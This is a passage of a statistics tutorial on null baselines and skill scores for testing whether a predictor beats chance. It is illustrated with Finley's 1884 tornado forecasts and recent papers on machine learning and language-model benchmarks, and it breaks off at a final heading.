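# Null baselines: how to test whether a learned predictor beats chance

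## What it means for a predictor to beat chance

A null baseline is a predictor that lacks some knowledge that people credit to a model. Its score on a set of test questions shows what anyone could get without that knowledge, so a higher score from the model is evidence that the model has it. Weather forecasters, statisticians and machine-learning researchers all use such baselines, often under looser names such as "chance", "random", "no skill" or "a naive forecast". These names cause confusion because a model can beat one version of chance and lose to another. The textbook example is a set of tornado forecasts from 1884.

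### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts, generally twice a day, for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. For each district, he forecast whether conditions would be favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. He published the results in July, and more than 95% of the forecasts were correct. Murphy (1996) pooled them into a single table in *The Finley Affair*. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, has the same counts.

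| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were correct 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. A forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have been correct 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed this out within two months. In his article, which Halbert (2021) transcribes in *Library Series*, Gilbert thought the forecasts showed progress and objected only to counting "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally hard to get right, since uniform forecasts of no tornado could match Finley's figures "without any study of the meteorological record". He then calculated how many of the 28 hits would be expected by chance. Tornadoes struck in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so 100 tornado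 forecasts made at random would score about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted 1.8 from both the 28 hits and the 123 cases in which a tornado was forecast, observed or both, which gave a success ratio of 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.216.

Murphy recounts the other replies that followed. The logician Charles Sanders Peirce imagined a forecaster who is infallible some of the time and guesses the rest; an infallible share of 0.523 would reproduce Finley's record. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that came to 0.142 and later one that came to 0.355, though he claimed no scientific value for the second. So four ways of correcting the same table for luck gave four answers between 0.14 and 0.52. The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen concluded that no single number was enough and instead compared what happened after each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "tornado"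 calls and 0.9% of his "no tornado" calls.

That is a ratio of about thirty to one, which strongly suggests that Finley knew something. Yet he scored a lower percentage correct than a forecaster who knew nothing and always wrote "no tornado" would have. Compared with that forecaster, Finley gained one correct answer for each tornado call that came true and lost one for each that did not, so he gained 28 and lost 72. Anyone whose calls of a rare event come true less than half the time will have a lower percentage correct than someone who never predicts the event. The calls may still be worth making. In 1890 Nichols, another of the contributors, argued that the more a fulfilled warning is worth compared with the harm of a failed one, the lower the probability that justifies it, and gave tornadoes as an example.

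### Items, labels and scores

Each pairing of a district with a forecast period is an item. An item belongs to a class, here "tornado" or "no tornado", and its label is the class recorded for it. Labels can be wrong. Finley conceded that his 800-odd reporting stations could not cover the districts, so some tornadoes were probably recorded as "no tornado". The base rate of a class is the share of items that belong to it, which is 1.8% for "tornado" in Finley's data.

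A learned predictor, or model, gets its rules from labelled examples called the training set. Its developers compare versions of it on a second batch, the validation set. They hold back a third batch, the test set, until the end, because only examples not used to build or choose the model show how well it does on new ones. Finley had begun studying tornadoes in 1878, according to *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history from the US National Weather Service. The storms he studied before the spring of 1884 served as a training set, and that spring served as the test.

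Seven scores recur in what follows. The first four examples use Finley's table.

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are correct | 2,708 of 2,803: 96.6% |
| Precision | Share of "yes" predictions that come true | 28 of 100: 28% |
| Recall | Share of the real "yes" items that the predictor catches | 28 of 51: 55% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R); high only if both are high | 2 × 0.28 × 0.55 / (0.28 + 0.55) = 0.37 |
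| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Probability that a random "yes" item gets a higher score than a random "no" item, with ties counting half | "Yes" items at 0.9 and 0.4, "no" items at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2: 5 of 6 pairs in the right order, 0.83 |
| Brier score | Mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0; lower is better | A 70% forecast of rain: 0.09 if it rains, 0.49 if it stays dry |
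| Log loss | Mean of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened; lower is better | The same forecast: 0.36 if it rains, 1.20 if it stays dry |

Meteorologists often say "hit rate" for recall and "success ratio" for precision, as in *Forecast verification*, a reference site by the World Meteorological Organization working group JWGFVR.

The choice of score can determine which forecaster ranks higher. If we treat Finley's calls as probabilities of 100% and 0%, his Brier score is 95 / 2,803 = 0.034, worse than the 0.018 of a constant 0% forecast. JWGFVR warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score with no real skill. AUROC depends only on whether tornado cases rank above the others, and it reverses the order. Finley gets 0.76, while any constant forecast gets 0.5 whatever the base rate. F1 also favours Finley, since a forecaster who never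 predicts a tornado catches none and scores zero. Log loss cannot separate the two, because it becomes infinite when a forecaster gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, and both did.

### The skill score

A raw score means little until it stands next to the baseline's. The skill score puts the two together as the share of the gap between the baseline and perfection that the model closes:

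skill = (model − baseline) / (perfect − baseline)

A perfect model gets 1, a model level with the baseline gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. The glossary of the American Meteorological Society gives this general form and notes that it works for just about any accuracy measure. For Finley's accuracy against "always no tornado", in counts of correct forecasts, it is

(2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44 / 51 = −0.86.

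The baseline left 51 errors to remove, and Finley added 44 more. Other baselines give the same forecasts a very different grade.

| Baseline | Its accuracy | Finley's skill against it |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss for every item | 50.0% | 0.93 |
| 100 "tornado" calls placed at random | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2% | −0.86 |

The 0.36 is Doolittle's second measure, which forecasters now call the Heidke skill score, after a meteorologist who proposed it again in 1926. The US Climate Prediction Center uses it to grade its outlooks, according to CPC's *Skill Score Explanation*. But JWGFVR write that random chance is usually not the best forecast to compare with, and that a long-term average or persistence (a forecast of no change) may be better.

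Pooling also hides a batch in which Finley beat the constant forecast. Murphy prints Finley's results in four batches, by month and length of forecast. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, Finley got 550 right out of 558, against 544 for the constant forecast, which gives him a skill score of 6 / 14 = 0.43. This is weak evidence of skill, because it is the best of four batches, the lead is six forecasts, and skill scores are unstable in small samples.

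### Five things "chance" can mean

The coin toss, the random placement and the constant forecast are all "chance" in somebody's usage. They differ in what they know. At least five kinds of null are in common use, in rough order of knowledge:

1. Blind guessing uses the names of the classes and nothing else. For Finley this is the coin toss.
2. Knowing the class frequencies is enough to name the most frequent class every time (the majority baseline), to guess each class as often as it occurs (a frequency-matched guesser), or to give every item the same probability, equal to the base rate (a base-rate forecast).
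3. Knowing a simple rule adds one easy regularity, for instance that some districts and months have more tornadoes than others. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton set the bar here in 1889: everyone ought to know the local climate, so forecasts gain value only once they do better than a statement of well-known climatic facts. Halbert suspects that Finley would have done no better than his own tornado climatology, though this is a hunch and nobody has run the numbers for it.
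4. Knowing how the model's own outputs are distributed means knowing how often the model gives each answer, but not which answer goes with which item. Gilbert's 100 scattered calls are a null of this kind. The modern way to build it is a prediction shuffle, which deals the model's real predictions out to the items at random.
5. Knowing the shared shock means knowing about an event that moves many items together, such as a storm system over half the country. Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, argued in 1887 that the forecasts concerned perhaps 50 special days on which tornadoes were very likely, and that the odds for an ordinary day of the year were therefore the wrong comparison. A forecaster who could recognise those days, with no idea which district was in danger, would already collect far more hits than a random guesser.

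Beating one of these nulls shows only that the predictor uses information the null lacks. Finley could beat the coin toss just by knowing that tornadoes are rare. His 28 hits, against an expected 1.8, show that his calls had some real connection with the storms. He could have achieved this by favouring stormy districts, by recognising stormy days, or by reading from the map where a tornado would form on a given day. Most people would count only the last as forecasting tornadoes, and the pooled table doesn't show which of the three he did.

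A null that uses more information is not always harder to beat. Placing 100 tornado calls at random uses more information than the constant forecast, because it copies how often Finley called tornadoes, but its accuracy is lower, at 94.7% against 98.2%. Finley called tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred, and the random placement repeats that overforecasting. A claim that a model "beats chance" is therefore incomplete without both the null and the score.

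### Null hypotheses and p-values

A model that has learned nothing beyond the baseline will sometimes outscore it by luck. To judge how surprising a lead is, statisticians start from the null hypothesis that the model has learned nothing beyond the baseline and any lead is due to luck. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?* gives the American Statistical Association's definition, which refers to a probability "under a specified statistical model", so a p-value is defined only relative to a particular null hypothesis.

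Suppose someone predicts ten tosses of a fair coin and gets eight right. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses, and 56 of them have eight or more right, so someone who is only guessing would do at least this well about one time in eighteen (p = 56 / 1,024, or 0.055).

One null hypothesis for Finley is that his 100 tornado calls fell at random among the 2,803 items. Under that hypothesis, the probability of 28 or more hits is below one in a billion billion. This calculation treats the items as independent, but one storm system can produce tornadoes in several districts on the same afternoon, so the true probability is higher, by an amount that can't be determined from the pooled counts. Even so, random placement cannot plausibly explain his record. A second null hypothesis is that he was no more accurate than the constant forecast. He got fewer items right than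 it did, so his record provides no evidence against this hypothesis.

People often misread a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% probability that the result was luck. The statistical association rejects this reading in its list of principles, which the Association for Psychological Science reprints. If 1,000 worthless models are each tested once, about 50 will reach a p-value of 0.05 or less, and all of those results will be luck. The probability that a result was luck depends on how many good models were in the pool, and the p-value contains no information about that. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of a model's advantage over chance. On a million test items, an advantage too small to matter can have a tiny p-value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found both mistakes widespread, even among people with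 advanced statistical training.

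## Baselines that use only the class frequencies

The simplest baselines need only the share of each class in the data. They require no training or simulation, because short formulas give their expected scores. The formulas differ by metric, and a guesser that is hard to beat on accuracy can be easy to beat on F1. A two-class task in which 10% of the items are positive (a base rate r of 0.1) shows most of the differences.

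### Accuracy

Suppose a test has m classes with shares p₁, …, pₘ, and a guesser that ignores the items picks class i with probability qᵢ. The guess has no connection with the item, so the two agree on class i with probability pᵢqᵢ, and the expected accuracy is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ.

Uniform guessing picks each of the m classes with probability 1/m. Its expected accuracy is 1/m whatever the class shares are, because the shares add up to 1. Frequency-matched guessing picks each class with probability equal to its share, so its expected accuracy is the sum of the squared shares. The majority baseline always picks the most frequent class, so its expected accuracy is that class's share.

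Because the q's add up to 1, the formula is a weighted average of the class shares, and an average cannot exceed its largest value. So no guesser of this kind beats the majority baseline, and the frequency-matched guesser equals it only when all the classes are equally common. With r = 0.1, the accuracy is 0.50 for uniform guessing, 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 for frequency-matched guessing, and 0.90 for the majority baseline. The frequency-matched guesses have the same mix of classes as the data, but they are less accurate than the majority baseline because a tenth of them are "positive" and nine out of ten of those are wrong.

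The choice of baseline can decide whether a model appears to beat chance. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) retested a finding about models that predict whether a person would like the room cooler, warmer or unchanged. The original study had found that a model does better when it learns from a cohort of similar people than from everyone at once. On a dataset from Singapore, the model that learned from everyone got 2,167 of 4,620 answers right, or 46.9%. The correct answer was "no change" 2,620 times, "warmer" 1,736 times and "cooler" 264 times. From those counts, uniform guessing would get 33.3%, well below the model; guessing in proportion to the class frequencies would get 46.6%, about the same as the model; and always answering "no change" would get 56.7%, about ten points above it.

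### F1

F1 changes the order. If a guesser answers "positive" at random on a share q of the items, a share r of those answers will be right, so its precision is r. It will also catch a share q of the real positives, so its recall is q. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 ≈ 2rq / (r + q).

The formula is exact when the guesser fixes the number of positive answers in advance, but approximate when it guesses each item independently, because the number of positive answers then varies.

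F1 increases with q, so the best guesser always answers "positive" and scores 2r / (1 + r). When r = 0.1, that is 0.182, compared with 0.167 for a coin toss and 0.10 for the frequency-matched guesser, whose F1 always equals r. The constant "negative", which had the best accuracy, has an F1 of zero. Whenever positives are the smaller class, the frequency-matched guesser scores lower than both the coin toss and the constant "positive".

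A random baseline of F1 = r, where r is the fraction of positive texts, is a poor choice as the only baseline. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to label texts by their moral themes, derived this value for its random baseline. In one dataset, 19.23% of the texts were positive for the theme of liberty, so the baseline was 0.1923. On the same texts, a coin toss would have scored 0.278, and labelling every text positive would have scored 0.323. A classifier with an F1 of 0.25 would therefore count as better than random while scoring below both. On a second set of texts, the models reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.87 for liberty, so the choice of baseline hardly matters there.

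With more than two classes, the F1 scores of the classes can be combined in several ways, each with its own baseline. Micro-F1 pools the counts, and it equals accuracy if every item has exactly one label. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average over the classes. The frequency-matched guesser has an F1 of pᵢ on class i, so its macro-F1 is 1/m whatever the class frequencies. A constant answer has a nonzero F1 on only one class, and its macro-F1 can't exceed 1/m. Weighted F1 weights each class's F1 by its share of the items, so the frequency-matched guesser again scores the sum of squared shares. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) derived this last result in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* and checked it by simulating random labels. With two classes, a constant answer has a higher weighted F1 than the matched guesser once the larger class has more than about 71% of the items.

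Hirsch and colleagues reported both micro-F1 and macro-F1, and whether the cohort models beat the baselines depends on the metric. On the Singapore data, the best cohort model had a median micro-F1 of 0.69 per person, against 0.64 for the majority answer, but its macro-F1 was 0.31, against 0.39 for a frequency-matched guesser. In a new dataset of 72 people, all the models and the majority baselines had a micro-F1 between 0.71 and 0.78, and the cohort models had a macro-F1 of about 0.30. Only a personal model, trained on each person's own earlier answers, was clearly ahead on macro-F1, with 0.51 and 0.41 on the two datasets. Even the personal models could do no better than a constant answer for some people. One participant answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. That person's model was right 224 times (97.0%) but caught none of the six exceptions, and a constant "no change" would have been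 right 225 times.

### Probabilities and rankings

For forecasts in the form of probabilities, the natural guesser gives every item the same number c. Its expected Brier score is

r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = r(1 − r) + (c − r)².

The first term on the right is the error from not being able to tell the items apart. The second is the added error from a wrong base rate, and it is zero when c = r. With r = 0.1, a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 and the base-rate forecast scores 0.09. The frequency-matched guesser uses the same knowledge to make yes-or-no guesses. It is wrong on 18% of items, and each wrong guess has a squared error of 1, so its Brier score is 0.18, double that of the base-rate forecast. People who treat 0.25 as the chance level for Brier scores are assuming a base rate of one half. On this task, a model that scored 0.10 would look excellent compared with 0.25 but would still be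 worse than the base-rate forecast.

Log loss follows the same pattern. It is 0.693 (ln 2) for the constant 50% forecast, 0.325 for the base-rate forecast, and infinite for the yes-or-no guessers, as it was for Finley.

| Predictor, with r = 0.1 | Accuracy | F1 | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each item | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.50 | infinite |
| Frequency-matched guesser | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.18 | infinite |
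| Always "negative" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | infinite |
| Always "positive" | 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.90 | infinite |
| Constant forecast of 50% | – | – | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| Base-rate forecast of 10% | – | – | 0.09 | 0.325 |

Metrics that depend only on the ranking of the items have simpler baselines. The baseline for AUROC is 0.5, as before. Average precision is computed by going down the list from the highest-scored item, recording the precision at each real positive, and averaging those values. Its baseline is close to r, so an average precision of 0.3 is well above chance when r = 0.1 and below chance when r = 0.5. In small test sets the baseline is somewhat above r, because a positive ranked first by luck adds a precision of 1 to the average. With 100 items, 10 of them positive, the baseline is 0.138.

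### The Dutch Draw

van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, replaced the choice between guessers with a calculation. They take a whole family of random classifiers and work out which member has the best expected score on the metric in question.

A test set has M items, of which P are positive. A Dutch Draw classifier labels k randomly chosen items positive and the rest negative. Since k can be any whole number from 0 to M, the family of Dutch Draw classifiers includes the two constant answers (k = 0 and k = M), a close variant of the coin toss (k = M/2) and the frequency-matched guesser (k = P).

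Picking k items at random is like drawing k balls from an urn without putting any back. The number of true positives, TP, therefore follows the hypergeometric distribution:

Pr(TP = s) = C(P, s) × C(M − P, k − s) / C(M, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The mean is kP/M. If a matched guesser picks 10 items out of 100 and 10 are positive, it expects one hit. It gets none 33% of the time, one 41% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time.

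TP determines the other three cells of the table: k − TP false positives, P − TP false negatives, and M − P − k + TP true negatives. For a given k, most metrics are linear functions of TP, so substituting the mean of TP into the formula gives the expected score. F1 is 2TP / (P + k), so its expectation is 2kP / (M(P + k)), which is the earlier 2rq / (r + q) with r = P/M and q = k/M. The last step is to find the k that gives the best expected score.

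| Metric | Best random classifier | Expected score | With r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Always the more frequent class | larger of r and 1 − r | 0.90 |
| Precision | Any with at least one "positive" | r | 0.10 |
| Recall | Always "positive" | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | Always "positive" | 2r / (1 + r) | 0.182 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of the recalls of the two classes) | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Matthews correlation (correlation of predictions with labels, both coded 0 or 1) | Any that uses both answers | 0 | 0 |

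The baseline already has perfect recall, as the row for recall shows, so a high recall proves nothing on its own. For most metrics, either a constant answer scores best or every member of the family ties. One exception is the geometric mean of the two recalls, which is not a linear function of TP. With nine positives among ten items, the best classifier in the family labels only three of the ten positive, for an expected score of 0.40.

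No predictor that ignores the inputs can have a higher expected score than the best Dutch Draw baseline, as long as the items come in random order and the metric depends only on the four counts. Any such predictor labels some number k of the items positive. Because the order is random, those k items are a random draw, and the number of hits follows the same hypergeometric distribution as in the Dutch Draw. The predictor's expected score is therefore an average of Dutch Draw scores over the values of k that it might use, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. If a file instead lists all the positives first, or runs by date through a change in the base rate, a predictor can gain from an item's position alone.

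Van de Bijl and colleagues calculated the baselines for eight public datasets. The F1 baseline is 0.386 on Adult, a census dataset with 11,687 positives among 48,842 people, and 0.209 on Bank Marketing, with 5,289 among 45,211. It is 0.629 on Cleveland Heart Disease, where 139 of 303 patients are ill. (Their text gives 0.629 for Bank Marketing, but the formula agrees with their table, which gives 0.209.) They trained five standard algorithms with default settings on 90% of the Cleveland patients and tested them on the rest. Two of the five, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training cases), had a lower F1 than the baseline.

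They conclude that such models need another look, and they reject the excuse that nobody had tuned these models for F1, since the baseline is only a minimum. Falling below it is a reasonable warning sign but weak evidence that a model learned nothing, partly because the test set had about 30 patients and partly because an informative model can also fall below it. For example, a model that finds 70 of the 139 ill patients and wrongly flags 25 of the 164 healthy ones is right 69% of the time, against 54% for the majority baseline, so it plainly has some information about who is ill. Yet its F1 is 0.598, below the F1 baseline. Like Finley's forecasts, it falls short because of how often it predicts "positive", and a lower threshold might raise its F1 above the baseline without any further learning.

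### Choosing a metric when one class is rare

When classes are imbalanced, accuracy, micro-F1 and the raw Brier score can look good even if the model has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy and AUROC avoid this problem because their baseline is always 0.5. So do the Matthews correlation and Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement, because their baseline is always 0. But a fixed baseline doesn't make scores comparable between datasets. The metrics that are least sensitive to the base rate can also make a model look more useful than it is.

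Suppose a model catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives, and only the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Balanced accuracy stays at 0.90 while precision, the share of alarms that are correct, drops from nine in ten to one in twelve. AUROC would not change either, because the model separates the classes equally well in all three rows, but someone who has to act on the alarms needs to know the precision. For rare events, it is therefore sensible to report AUROC or the Matthews correlation to show that the model has learned something, and precision or average precision next to the base rate to show how useful it is. For probabilities, the Brier score or log loss should be reported alongside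 the score of the base-rate forecast, or as a skill score against it.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by resampling the data to make the classes equal. In *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift*, Medeiros, Silva and Miranda (2026) used source code to predict which software tests are flaky, meaning that they can pass or fail without any change to the code. They had 91 flaky tests and 22,349 stable ones, a base rate of 0.4%. They drew 91 stable tests at random, trained and tested only on the balanced set, and repeated the draw 30 times. Their best model, a random forest, had a precision of 0.92, an F1 of 0.86 and a Matthews correlation of 0.75.

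When the classes are the same size, the majority baseline has no majority class to predict. Medeiros and colleagues report an F1 of 0.13 for it and rightly call the number meaningless, since it depends on how the software breaks ties. Their figures (precision 0.10, recall 0.20, F1 0.13) match a predictor that predicts "flaky" for every test in one fold out of five and "stable" for every test in the other four. Always predicting "flaky" would have given an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than all three baselines in the paper. The best of those, a rule based on ten telltale words, had an F1 of 0.64. The random forest also scores above 0.667, so the finding stands, with a somewhat smaller margin.

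Precision is affected more. The paper warns that its precision applies to an artificial class ratio, but its counts allow a rough correction. The random forest wrongly flagged about 8% of stable tests. If that rate held for all 22,349 stable tests, the model would raise around 1,840 false alarms and correctly flag about 75 flaky tests, for a precision of about 4%. This is still nearly ten times the base rate, so the words in the code are informative, but a developer would check about 25 stable tests for each flaky one. Medeiros and colleagues recommend comparing such studies by AUROC and the Matthews correlation. AUROC should carry over to the natural ratio, but the Matthews correlation would drop from 0.75 to about 0.17 even with the same true-positive and false-positive rates. Balancing the training set may help a model learn, but the test set should keep the class ratio expected in use.

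### Where the frequencies should come from

The Dutch Draw and the random baseline of Sharma and colleagues both take their class counts from the test set, but no real forecaster has those counts in advance. Hirsch and colleagues give their baselines only the training labels, as they would a model, which is the better default.

A baseline that uses the class frequencies of the test set usually scores better than one that uses the training frequencies, but the difference is often small. Suppose 10% of the training items and 14% of the test items are positive. Forecasting the training frequency for every test item gives a Brier score of 0.1220, and forecasting the test frequency gives 0.1204. Comparing a model with the second score slightly understates its skill. The baseline's accuracy is the same in both cases unless the majority class changes between the two sets. Researchers can report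 the training-frequency baseline as the main result and add the test-frequency baseline as a check. If the model beats only the training-frequency baseline, its advantage may come only from a better estimate of the overall rate.

When comparing datasets, there are good reasons to compute the baseline from each dataset's own label counts. Sharma and colleagues trained models to detect distorted patterns of thinking in messages to therapists, once with labels from human annotators and once with labels from GPT-4. The two sets of labels had a different mix of classes, so the F1 scores were not directly comparable. They converted each F1 score to a skill score against the frequency-matched guesser. In one comparison, the weighted F1 was 0.559 with GPT-4's labels and 0.384 with the human labels, and the skill scores were 0.438 and 0.257. These scores imply baselines of about 0.22 and 0.17, so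 the mix of classes explains only a little of the gap. The skill scores don't show which labels are right, because each model was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, and three psychology experts who compared the labels were split.

Class frequencies that shift over time can make a baseline too easy to beat. For example, a share price might rise on 55% of days in the training period but only 45% in the test period. The majority baseline from the training data predicts "up" every day and is right 45% of the time. A model that predicts "down" every day beats it by ten points, even though it can't distinguish the days when the price rises from the days when it falls. The remedy is to update the baseline during the test, using only the outcomes known by each date. The baseline should be able to adapt to recent data if the model can.

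Even AUROC has no fixed baseline when someone pools periods with different base rates. Suppose there are two periods of 100 items, with 10 positives in the first and 40 in the second, and a forecaster gives every item the base rate of its period. These forecasts don't distinguish between items in the same period. Yet the AUROC over all 200 items is 0.70, because most of the positives come from the second period and most of the negatives from the first. Calculating AUROC within each period and then averaging gives 0.5.

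When the data come from many people, the class frequencies can be computed across everyone or separately for each person. In the Singapore data, predicting the most frequent answer across everyone gave a median accuracy of 0.64, while predicting each person's own most frequent answer gave 0.70, just above the best cohort model's 0.69. The frequency-matched guesser that beat the cohort models on macro-F1 also used personal frequencies, estimated from ten of the person's own answers. A cohort model for a newcomer may have none of those answers, or only one. This baseline shows that ten answers from a person are more useful for prediction than the cohort's data, which matters when deciding whether to collect them. It is too strict as a test of whether a cohort model has learned anything about a new person.

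### When random answers earn different amounts

A test that mixes question types has no single chance level. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline is the average of 1/m over the questions, where m is the number of options in each question. Partial credit makes the baseline harder to calculate, and the simplest solution is to generate random answers and score them by the same rule as the real ones.

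*TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how random answers score on 3,000 questions about synthetic time series such as heart rates and web traffic. The questions require three skills: choosing the right time scale, finding the right moment, and combining evidence from separate intervals. One scoring rule depends on the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer must match exactly, but a count that is off by one earns half a point, as does a time that is off by more than an hour but no more than a day. On questions that needed just one skill, random answers of the right form scored 0.692 for time scale, 0.278 for finding the moment and 0.200 for combining intervals. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of yes-or-no and category questions in the time-scale group, where a random answer is more often right.

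ChatTS-14B, a model built for time series, scored 0.598 on the time-scale questions, which is lower than random answers would score. Time-MQA, another specialised model, scored 0.350.

The different floors also affect comparisons between the skills. Every model scored lower on combining intervals than on time scale, and Wang and colleagues take this as support for the view that combining is harder. Skill scores against the random answers support that view less consistently. GPT-4o's scores of 0.922 on time scale and 0.614 on combining become 0.75 and 0.52, so it still does worse on combining. Qwen3-32B's scores of 0.767 and 0.505 become 0.24 and 0.38, so it now does better on combining. The multiple-choice version of the test, where random answers score about 0.25 on each skill, gives better evidence for their view. Qwen3-32B drops from 0.77 on time scale to 0.56 on combining in that version,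 and most of the other models drop as well.

On the multiple-choice version, a model that scores close to chance may lack the knowledge, or it may have given the right answers in the wrong format. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.335, not far above the random 0.253, but 0.60 when a language model graded its free-text answers. It had often written out its reasoning where the test required a single letter, and the scoring rule gave zero for any answer the software could not read. Random guessers always answer in the right format, so they never lose points this way. The share of unreadable answers helps to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a formatting problem.

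## Simple rules and the strongest-baseline threshold

A predictor can beat every class-frequency baseline just by using one easy fact, such as that tomorrow usually resembles today. Testing whether it does more than that requires a baseline that uses the same fact. Six simple rules cover most cases, and each relies on information anyone could look up.

| Rule | Forecast | Hard to beat when |
|---|---|---|
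| Last value (persistence) | The most recent known outcome | Outcomes change slowly |
| Seasonal repeat | The outcome at the same point of the last cycle, such as last Monday at 6 pm | Daily, weekly or yearly cycles dominate |
| Momentum | The latest change continues, so what rose will rise again | Trends outlast the forecast period |
| Group average | The average past outcome for the item's group, such as its district and month | Groups differ a lot from one another |
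| Small regression | A weighted sum of a few features, with weights from the training data | One or two features carry most of the information |
| Market price or crowd forecast | The probability that traders or human forecasters gave at the time | Many informed people have studied the question |

The last rule copies the price from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. A price of 30 cents is therefore roughly a 30% forecast. The price may reflect a great deal of knowledge about the event, but a predictor can copy it without having any of that knowledge.

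The strongest simple rule depends on the data. For a series with mean μ, variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between neighbouring values, always forecasting the mean gives a mean squared error of σ². Repeating the last value gives 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is lower only if ρ is above 0.5. A regression on the last value forecasts μ + ρ(last value − μ) and has an error of σ²(1 − ρ²), which is never worse than either. At ρ = 0.8 the three errors are 1.00, 0.40 and 0.36 in units of σ², and at ρ = 0.3 they are 1.00, 1.40 and 0.91.

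Yes-or-no outcomes behave much the same way. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. The majority baseline, which always predicts dry, is wrong 30% of the time. Persistence is wrong each time the weather switches. If 60% of rainy days are followed by another rainy day, the weather switches from wet to dry on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of days and back equally often, so persistence is wrong 24% of the time. If only 40% of rainy days are followed by another, it is wrong 36% of the time. Persistence therefore beats the majority baseline only if the rarer outcome repeats more than half the time.

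Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026), in *IND-Eval*, used the seasonal repeat as the reference for 187 forecasting tasks from oil wells, factories and power systems. They divided each model's error by the error of the seasonal repeat, so a value below 1 means the model did better. TimesFM-3, the best of three pretrained forecasting models, averaged 0.713. They also trained a small model on data simulated to resemble offshore wells. It scored 0.668 and 0.698 on two kinds of well trouble, but 1.137 on 54 general tasks, beating the seasonal repeat on only 21 of them.

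The baseline should also suit the metric. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict the benchmark scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from written descriptions of the benchmarks. For results from 2023–2024, a constant baseline that always predicted the test set's own mean score was off by 21.4 points on average. The median minimizes mean absolute error, so it might have been a stronger constant baseline. A rule that averaged the scores of the most similar descriptions was off by 19.9 points. GPT-5's average error was much lower than both, at 14.7 points. Qwen3-32B's was 19.6, almost two points better than the mean baseline but only 0.3 better than the similarity rule.

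### Choosing the baseline before the test

The strongest-baseline threshold is the score of the best of several trivial predictors. A model that clears it has done more than any rule on the list. The threshold is fair only if researchers choose the baseline without looking at the test results:

1. List the candidates in advance, including the rule that a practitioner would try first.
2. Fit them on the training set. This covers group averages, regression weights and the length of the season.
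3. Score them on the validation set with the metric that will judge the model, and choose the best.
4. Freeze the choice. The baseline may take in new outcomes during the test only if the model can too.
5. Score the frozen baseline and the model once on the test set.

If you skip the third step and use whichever baseline scores best on the test set, the threshold will be too high on average. Suppose five baselines all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the test has 100 items. Each score has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, and the highest of five independent scores averages 65.7%. A model with a true accuracy of 63% would often score below that threshold, although it is better than all five baselines. Real baselines tend to get the same items right, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the highest averages 64.0%.

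Authors who report whichever baseline they beat make the opposite error. The lowest of the five independent scores averages 54.3%. A model exactly as good as the five rules is equally likely to finish in any of the six places, so it beats at least one rule five times out of six, and all of them only one time in six. The error grows when the rules differ in quality, since the author can choose one known to be weak.

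Choosing the baseline rule on validation data removes the upward bias, because the test items play no part in the choice. It leaves a downward bias, since the rule with the best validation score is sometimes not truly the best, but this bias is usually small because the chosen rule tends to be about as good as the best one. Choosing on the test set also does little harm if the model still beats the chosen rule, because the threshold was too high. If the model falls short, however, someone may wrongly conclude that it has learned nothing. Publishing the scores of all the candidates lets readers check the choice, but a claim that the model beats every one of them needs its own statistical test.

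### When one feature beats thousands of models

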